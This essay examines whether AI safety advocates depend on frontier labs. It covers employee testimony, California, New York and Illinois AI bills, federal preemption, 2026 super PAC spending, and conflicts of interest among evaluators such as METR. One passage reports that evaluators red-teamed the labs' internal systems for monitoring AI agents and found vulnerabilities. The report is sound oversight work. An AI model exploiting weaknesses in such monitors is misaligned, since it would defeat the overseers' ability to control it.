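Labs no longer need non-disparagement clauses to discourage criticism, because the people who know most about a lab often have the strongest financial reason to keep quiet. With a share sale approaching, employees who damage the company's reputation could reduce the value of their own savings. Coxon had less to lose than employees who stay longer, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly.

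Advocates also need to distinguish testimony from documents, which are easier to check but often riskier for an employee to provide. Coxon's account of the mood at Anthropic became more credible when Hubinger and Marks agreed with it, but three people from one company can share a mistaken view. The Brockman messages gave reporters a record with dates and exact words. Leaking such a record usually breaks a confidentiality agreement, and American whistleblower laws give little protection to someone who sends it to a newspaper.

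Employees can cooperate even when their company would rather they didn't, so their cooperation is a separate resource from the company's. It is most valuable for putting a problem on the agenda and for telling outsiders which questions to ask. It can't replace sustained access to models and internal data, because an employee can't authorise METR to spend eleven weeks examining a lab's records or provide a year of comparable measurements in a resignation letter.

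A lab's cooperation is hard to separate from its employees' cooperation in practice. When a lab agrees to help an evaluator, its employees do most of the work, as Korbak did for METR. A company can therefore sign a generous access agreement and weaken it by making its staff afraid to talk. Legislators could reduce that risk by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may legally share information with.

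## Which AI laws passed with the labs' support and which without it

Employees and evaluators can warn legislators about risks, but a bill still has to get through a legislature and past a governor. Safety nonprofits have helped write several frontier AI bills since 2024, and the labs have rarely agreed on them.

If advocates depend on the labs, bills that the labs oppose should fail, and other bills should pass only after their sponsors make changes the labs want. A lab's endorsement therefore means more if it came while the outcome was still in doubt and before the sponsors had removed the toughest parts.

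| Measure | Nonprofits' role | Labs' positions | Main changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Three groups sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic mildly favourable after amendments | Less power for the state to sue before harm occurs | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Three groups sponsored it | Anthropic for, after late cuts; OpenAI lobbied against | No audits; maximum fine cut by 90% | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
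| New York RAISE Act | Safety groups campaigned for it | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final deal | No ban on releasing unsafe models; fines cut by 90% | Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The Secure AI Project helped to shape it | OpenAI and Anthropic for; trade groups against | Clearer audit rules; later start | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |
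| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Safety groups opposed it | Anthropic against; OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules | A last-minute compromise collapsed | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |

### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Wiener's office listed three sponsors, the state's term for outside groups that formally promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode.

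OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made several of them. One limited the attorney general's power to sue a company over poor safety practices before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the company had "mixed feelings" because it feared that precise testing requirements would soon be out of date. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

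The veto is consistent with the view that the safety community depends on the labs, but Newsom gave other reasons for it. In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis by the California Legislature, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to rules that were not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and he criticised the bill for covering only the largest models. The objection about model size is hard to take at face value, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also concentrates on the largest developers. His request for evidence is more believable, since he set up a working group of academics and industry experts to provide it. He may have wanted both to get better evidence and to avoid a fight with the state's richest industry.

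Wiener built SB 53 on the working group's report. The bill started as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and public computing power, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Wiener didn't add the disputed transparency rules until July. An Assembly committee passed a fuller version 10–0, which included independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million.

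The sponsors gave up much of this in the last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes and says their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, the sponsors did the following:

- They cut the maximum fine to $1 million. For a company that only just meets the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.
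- They raised that threshold from $100 million, which left out powerful developers that don't yet sell much.
- They narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those in which harm actually occurs.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- They let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models from the public and send the state confidential summaries.

The amended SB 53 is dated 5 September. Three days later, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said it would formalise what Anthropic and other labs already did. The company also asked for additions, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 that week.

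People outside the negotiations can't tell which company obtained which cut to the bill. KQED links to a Politico report that the amendments had "apparent input from OpenAI" and others. OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the lobbying, asked for Wiener's correspondence with the industry, but state law lets legislators withhold it. Lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence the bill before endorsing it. Trade groups on record against the bill included the Chamber of Progress, while TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended.

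Anthropic's support may have helped persuade Newsom, as KQED suggested at the time, but the bill also followed the advice of a group he had appointed, which gave him a good reason to sign it whatever Anthropic thought. The late cuts to the bill are better evidence of the industry's influence than the endorsement, because the sponsors dropped audits that a committee had unanimously approved.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

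A group that opposes a lab can face burdensome legal demands even if its bill passes. In August 2025, while Encode was promoting SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed it in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI sent broad subpoenas to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it, asking for their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked Encode for messages about its support for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner.

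OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that several other groups had publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued. The company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

A defendant can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a friendly brief. OpenAI's request about SB 53 is harder to justify on those grounds, because a California transparency bill had little to do with whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. Whatever OpenAI intended, Encode, a small organisation, received the request during the final weeks of the fight over the bill. SB 53 still passed, but a nonprofit that has to hire lawyers and search its files has less time for legislators. TechCrunch also found that many nonprofit leaders would discuss the episode only anonymously, for fear of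 retaliation.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York is the best evidence that the industry can weaken a popular bill. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote it, wanted to go further than California. The bill would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. According to the Public Press, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported the bill, and polls showed that 84% of New Yorkers did too.

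Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to act on the bill, so opponents had half a year to lobby her. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. The group also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the bill, which appeared more than six million times. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against the power of large technology companies and had supported the bill, complained that the super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores as its first named target when he ran for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman helped fund the super PAC.

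Hochul responded by proposing to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes a source who had read the draft and suspected that "the super PAC scared her". Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. Both sides had raised money for her re-election. Bores co-hosted a dinner that brought in nearly $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco.

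The sponsors won back some of their bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that companies must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough to require a report. A new state office will oversee the law. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have covered developers based on their training spending, regardless of revenue. They also lost a provision, written partly with China's DeepSeek in mind, aimed at companies that train small models on the outputs of large ones.

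The value of the 72-hour deadline depends on what counts as an incident. Under the original bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had been hurt. The Public Press found that the amended version, like California's law, requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A faster deadline is of little use to a regulator if it starts only after someone has been hurt. Gounardes told the newsroom that his side "could not get them to see our point of view" on importing California's approach. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes, is more positive and describes a win despite millions of dollars in lobbying. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

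OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law once Hochul had agreed to sign it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the New York Times that the combination of New York's and California's laws was "a big step in the right direction", as reported by Global Relay, a compliance news service. These endorsements came too late to have helped the bill pass, but they show that the labs were comfortable with the pared-down version.

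The labs' demands don't fully explain Hochul's rewrite of RAISE. Gounardes blamed pressure from venture capitalists and industry groups, and only some of their money came from people at the labs. Hochul also went further than the local industry wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, preferred parts of RAISE to the Californian wording, but Hochul ignored those preferences in her proposal. She may have wanted a single standard for New York and California, or worried about the federal government. Transformer put her rewrite in the same weekly headline as President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

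### Illinois keeps the audits

Advocates made up some of these losses in Illinois, where SB 315 follows the California and New York laws but adds a mandatory annual audit by an outside firm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York's legislators had approved a similar requirement, which negotiators later removed.

Illinois legislators kept their audit requirement even though NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. These groups argued that nobody had yet established how to audit a lab or who was qualified to do it. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators looked into this and found enough specialist and accounting firms to do the work. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0.

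OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout, so its passage doesn't show that a state can require audits against the wishes of all the labs. It does show that advocates don't need the whole industry's support. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association have both had Google and Meta as members. The bill passed by such large margins that no single endorsement is likely to have decided the vote, although some legislators may have voted yes because two leading labs said they could accept it.

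The labs gave up less than the audit requirement might suggest. Legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, in response to both Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, which wanted the audits. They also postponed the start by a year and stated that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI telling senators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market, so a company that expects to face state laws has good reason to want those three states' laws to be similar.

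Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was also backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability if their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if a model had helped someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, so advocates who wanted to defeat it had one lab on their side and another against them, although both labs supported the audits in the same legislature.

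Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, called SB 315 "a huge step forward" but said the next step was for outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release. His group had seen California drop audits in September 2025 and helped pass them in Illinois eight months later. That record supports the argument that a weak first law can lead to a stronger one, but the movement is still far from the ban on unsafe releases that New York's legislators approved in June 2025.

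### Federal preemption

Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety, but it has repeatedly refused to override state AI laws. The first attempt to override them was a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. OpenAI had asked the White House for federal relief from state rules in March of that year. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. State attorneys general, child-safety groups, several Republican governors, and musicians who feared losing protection against AI imitations also opposed it.

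Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls its writer's complaint, after the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz reached a compromise, that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously. Safety groups and Anthropic were only parts of the winning coalition, which was so broad that one company's opposition was probably not essential.

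Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump then issued his executive order, but an order can't repeal state laws. In 2026 the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER AI Act both combined federal duties with limits on the states. Hashim and Irwin describe rival proposals from Democrats that omit preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell wants government and independent experts to monitor frontier models constantly, and Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs want a federal standards agency with an emergency switch for shutting models down. The policy analyst Adam Thierer replied that no national framework would succeed unless Cantwell took preemption seriously.

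For a year and a half, much of the industry has failed to get one of the things it most wanted from Congress. This is good evidence that independent groups, allied with others, can block a policy that powerful companies favour. It is weaker evidence that they can pass a policy of their own, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. That makes blocking easier for everybody, including companies that want to stop a safety law.

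### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The safety community disagrees about the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, which critics such as themayadecline find too weak.

Anthropic's draft defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, almost the same figures as California's SB 53. The main problem is the draft's threshold for action. SB 53 makes developers plan for and report on any "foreseeable and material" risk of such a disaster. RAISE, as New York's legislators first passed it, would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk. Anthropic's draft would have the government wait to act until the risk was imminent.

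Evaluators might examine a model still in training and conclude that releasing it in four months would probably help an amateur make a dangerous virus. That risk is foreseeable and material, and most people would call it unreasonable. But it may not be imminent, because the company still has four months to change course. Anthropic's draft might therefore make an official wait until the company was ready to release the model, when stopping it would be most expensive and the company would have the strongest reason to go to court.

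Anthropic could answer that emergency powers over private companies should be narrow, since a hostile administration might use broad ones to punish a lab it disliked. That worry is plausible, because Trump's allies have been attacking the company by name. The speed limit Amodei proposed in November would also restrict Anthropic itself. But the draft is useful evidence of what the safety community might have to give up to cooperate with even the most sympathetic lab.

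### What campaign money bought in 2026

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on independent campaigning in the midterm elections by 6 November, according to Gage's figures from federal filings. Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million of that, and groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million. The industry's side had seemed certain to spend more when Leading the Future launched with over $100 million in 2025.

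| Side | Main sources of money | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First network | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm); gifts from Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
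| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was at least $3.2 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

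The results look less impressive when we account for party. Gage names 13 candidates whom Public First or Leading the Future supported in notable races. One of them, Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, was running for Congress against another Democrat, so party can't explain his win. Of the other 12, all four Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right 11 times out of 12, whereas guessing that the safety side would always win would have been right seven times.

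The clearest example is Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. The safety network lost this race in a year when it was said to have triumphed, but party affiliation explains the result better than AI policy does.

The populists' record of 11 wins out of 11 needs the same scrutiny. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 wins came against ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the swing to the Democrats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and his is the only defeat that the swing can't explain. Guardrails drew criticism for opposing him. *AI safety money floods into political races*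 (Curi, 2026) reports that some Democrats thought the group's willingness to attack their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

Leading the Future, a super PAC, defeated Alex Bores, who had written a law it disliked. Hashim and Irwin report that it spent $8.2 million against him in a New York primary, more than a quarter of everything it had spent by mid-October. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The campaign may still have frightened other legislators who were considering sponsoring a bill, an effect that counting seats would miss.

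The safety side's money was perhaps most useful in keeping politicians from fearing the industry's super PACs, which it can do even if it changes very few votes. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Axios that he stepped in because politicians might otherwise stay silent to avoid a "ruthless" and wealthy opponent. Hashim thinks that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the super PACs.

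### Whose money it was

Much of the safety side's larger total came from one lab, Anthropic, so it does not show that advocates can win without the labs. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported Anthropic's first $20 million for Public First Action in early 2026. Anthropic's contributions eventually reached $40 million, more than Gage lists for any single backer of Leading the Future.

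Anthropic's share of the $44.4 million in campaign spending is uncertain. Some of its $40 million may not be in that total, because a nonprofit like Public First Action can spend money on issue advertising, staff and lobbying, none of which has to be counted there. Other groups also contributed to the total. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million. Without Anthropic's money, the safety side might well have had less to spend than its opponents.

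Gifts from lab employees are separate from support by the labs themselves. Curi counts $48 million in spending and donations by safety groups and individuals up to mid-October, including gifts from researchers such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. The group Dream NYC raised money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. It is hardly cooperation by OpenAI when one of its researchers gives money to defeat candidates whom the company's president has helped to fund. But the salary and shares that make such gifts possible come from the lab's success. Even if no executive asks for a favour, a movement that relies on these gifts has a financial stake in the companies it wants to restrain.

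Some money came from outside the companies and their staff. Chris Larsen, who co-founded the payments company Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, and teachers' and professors' unions gave to Guardrails Alliance. Guardrails had raised $11.7 million by October, though it also has donors who work in the AI industry. These sums are small compared with Anthropic's gift, but a few years ago one of them would have been a large budget for an AI advocacy group.

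### Governors, incidents and a national swing

The bills differed in more than lab support. Governors seem to have been a much bigger obstacle than legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the original RAISE Act over the objections of much of the industry, but California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and New York's rewrote the RAISE Act. Governors have to think about the state's economy and their next campaign, and lobbyists can concentrate on one person. Advocates who want to know whether they need the labs might do better to ask what a particular governor needs in order to sign.

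Illinois governor JB Pritzker apparently needed little persuading to sign SB 315. When he signed it, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. His statement was very different from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, though both governors are Democrats, and the labs' positions explain only part of the difference. Newsom has since moved a long way. In November 2026 he published a plan for state-assigned evaluators and emergency shutdowns that in some respects goes beyond SB 1047.

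Events had made his earlier caution harder to defend. Dougherty reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor in Illinois, cited a mass shooting inspired by AI, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. The attack on Hugging Face came weeks after SB 315 became law, and the resignations at Anthropic followed in September. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, describes politicians demanding immediate action that week. By the autumn of 2026, a bill that would have looked alarmist in 2024 might have seemed modest, regardless of the labs' position.

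The public has long supported regulation, but that support has not been enough on its own. RAISE had the backing of 84% of New Yorkers, and Hochul still replaced most of it. Since then, politicians have changed their view of how much voters care, and business power depends on that view in Culpepper's account. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which paid advertising used messages about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It counted two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to present it as a success. But it fairly points out that campaigns usually test a message on voters before spending large sums on it.

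Most of those advertisements were about the cost of living, data centres or corruption. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races. This is compatible with Hashim's judgement that AI did not decide most people's votes, because an issue can matter in a few close races without deciding most votes nationally. Representative Lori Trahan (2026) goes further than either in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, treating the midterms as a vote for AI guardrails that her party must deliver before 2028. She has an interest in that reading because she co-authored a bill that many in her party dislike.

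Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law than Trahan's bill in early 2027, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. The morning after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. They would also need Trump's signature. If the law passes, the main cause will be a national swing that safety groups did not create and no lab controls.

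It may not look that way in the record. Hashim also predicts that AI companies will tone down their opposition, because they don't want to annoy Congress and are preparing for a possible Democratic president. Labs that expect to lose have good reason to endorse a bill early and ask for changes to its details. A strong federal law could then pass with several labs' endorsement, even if those labs would have opposed the same text in 2024.

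## Whether ties to labs make advocates less credible

Opponents of AI regulation often point out that safety groups have donors, friends and former colleagues at the labs. Such ties may bias what advocates say or make people trust them less, and either can happen without the other. An evaluator who has dinner with lab staff every week might write a fair report that nobody believes, while another might be too lenient for years and still be trusted, because few readers check who funds the work.

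METR seems to have kept the confidence of much of the press. Critics had been disputing its independence for two months when it published its assessment of Anthropic in November, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) still called it "an independent monitoring group".

### Donors, families and shared offices

Coefficient Giving still gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large grantmaker. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article tracing these links, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has affected Coefficient Giving's decisions and no safeguard that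 would prevent it from doing so.

Some grantees depend heavily on one funder. Epoch AI is the research group whose benchmark index Anthropic adapted. Its list of large donations, *Funders*, shows $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since April 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it kept operating on its savings. The reason for the drop isn't public, and large grants often arrive at irregular intervals. But a group whose income can fall that far in a year has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its donors.

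SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores labs on their safety practices, has ties to labs through its funding and its advisory board. The article names Tallinn as its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher on the board advises on the rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, though SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score over time from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may rank first because of bias or because its practices are the best of a poor group, and it's impossible to tell which from the ranking alone.

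People, as well as money, move between AI labs, funders and evaluators. METR had hired Tom Cunningham from OpenAI before it hired Benton and Engels. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money to AI safety, and later co-founded Guidelight, one of twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped these careers and grants and asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures". The question is fair, though the oil industry has had decades to produce independent experts and frontier AI has had only a few years.

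### METR's rules and its critics

METR's ties to labs have drawn the most criticism because Amodei named it as an example when he promised to let evaluators into Anthropic. Within days, Gyges (2026) said in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not.

METR has stricter funding rules than most of the field. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down gifts from employees of frontier labs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

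| Possible source of bias | METR's rule or disclosure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Money from labs | Accepts none | Labs give it free use of their models |
| Gifts from lab employees | Accepts none from frontier labs' staff | Investors in labs can still give through intermediaries |
| Friendships | Has disclosed "strong social ties" between some staff and lab employees | The friendships continue |
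| Shared premises | Has disclosed that it works at Constellation, a research centre that hosts some lab staff | Evaluators and lab staff still share a building |
| Job offers | Disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | The evaluator still worked on the assessment of Anthropic |

Gyges credits METR with being open about its social ties but judges those ties against the standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and the firm's managers could not have such ties either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under those standards.

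METR's own policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, similarly requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Some reasonable outsiders plainly trust METR less because of the friendships. METR could answer that the people who understand frontier models mostly know each other, so banning friendships would leave almost nobody to do the work. That is a good reason to disclose the ties, but it doesn't make them harmless.

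Gyges objects that labs give METR free tokens, which Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. This objection is reasonable because a lab can stop supplying them. Gyges has a weaker objection to the $10 million that METR received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving had funded the programme, and Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

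METR's other supporters include the British government's AI institute, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from Jane Street. These sources make METR much less dependent on Coefficient Giving than Epoch AI is. But Jane Street itself has invested in Anthropic, so even these sources have some connection to the labs.

Gyges also complains that METR didn't correct Amodei when he compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. METR had earlier described its role more modestly in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not count as audits and that it had not meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges is right that METR is far too small to supervise a company with thousands of employees. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, not all of whom evaluate labs.

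METR's publications are the best evidence against the charge of bias. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it released five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them, including the critical ones from May and November. METR's *Updates* also records that a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

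These findings must have been unwelcome, but none required a lab to stop anything. In both the May and November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or its reading of a threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. That judgement about the risk may well have been correct. METR has shown that it will embarrass a company that gives it access, but it has not yet shown that it would tell the public that such a company's newest model was too dangerous to use.

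### Gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents METR and other evaluators, wrote the roughly 19-page AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the rules of scientific journals, some of which fit on one page, are stricter than AEF-1 on several points.

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluator works for the lab or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but it doesn't cover past or future jobs. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under that rule, Cunningham would have had to declare his time at OpenAI when METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the company, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of it in the report's checklist. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could also truthfully answer "No" to the question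 about simultaneous employment, though METR disclosed the talks anyway.

Bak-Coleman uses an invented example to show how much the checklist could miss. A brother and sister start a lab with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the lab, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, so an honest evaluator would probably mention these, but checklists matter most for people who would rather not disclose their conflicts.

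AEF-1 also covers control by the lab under evaluation more fully than control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from the job. American heart specialists handle a similar problem when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

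The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September, says labs should avoid evaluators that the labs own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or whose pay depends on the findings. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had announced a business partnership in December 2025, with plans for Accenture to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. That partnership looks like the kind of commercial relationship the signatories wanted to exclude.

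### Dependence without interference

In March 2026, an essay that circulated among effective altruists described how funding could weaken oversight without any donor giving orders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises the cycle. The movement steers talented people into AI companies, and some of those companies become very valuable, making their employees rich. The employees then donate through the movement's usual channels, which fund the groups that evaluate the companies.

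Donors give to groups whose work makes sense to them, and donors with the same employer, friends and financial interests will often agree about what makes sense. They may see a group that designs tests for labs as practical and a group that wants the labs to stop as naive. After several years of grants, there would be more people designing tests and fewer calling for a halt, even if nobody had changed their mind to please a donor.

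On this account, ties to labs do damage by reducing advocates' ability to criticize the labs. A research institute that relies on a drug company's money has a problem even if the drug works and the researchers are honest, because it may be unable to say so when a drug doesn't work. Nobody would find this out until a drug failed, so evidence that evaluators have behaved well so far can't fully answer the argument.

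It is hard to distinguish this kind of capture from donors funding what they believe in, as donors to every movement do. The essay tries to make its claim testable by predicting that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on the labs will grow more slowly than the rest. It says the claim would be wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

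The record is mixed. The Center for AI Policy closed for lack of donors, which fits the argument, though its own mistakes contributed. Tallinn is a counterexample. He was an investor in Anthropic when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised the 2023 pause letter. An investor can evidently fund people who want to stop the company, at least if the investor worries about AI as much as Tallinn does.

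AI safety groups will probably face more pressure to accept money from people at the labs. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's employees will have shares to sell too. METR refuses gifts from lab employees, so as those employees get richer, groups without such a rule will be able to outbid it for researchers.

Anton Leicht's *The Flood* (2026) argues that lab employees should spend money on AI policy, but Leicht worries that too much of it will pass through a few established groups with similar views. If AI safety is identified with a handful of organisations, opponents can single them out, raise money against them and run advertisements about them. Opponents may not need to match their spending, because candidates who see two rich networks fight over a seat may decide to say nothing about AI.

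Leicht's remedy is to build many separate groups, including some that conservatives and pro-technology moderates would gladly work with. If politicians in every camp had received some of the money, none would gain much by leading a campaign against it. People who favour a single strong coalition reply that Democrats will drive regulation, that they can't win without unions and child-safety groups, and that donors should back the network that already has those allies. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks extra money achieves little in a race that both sides are already fighting hard.

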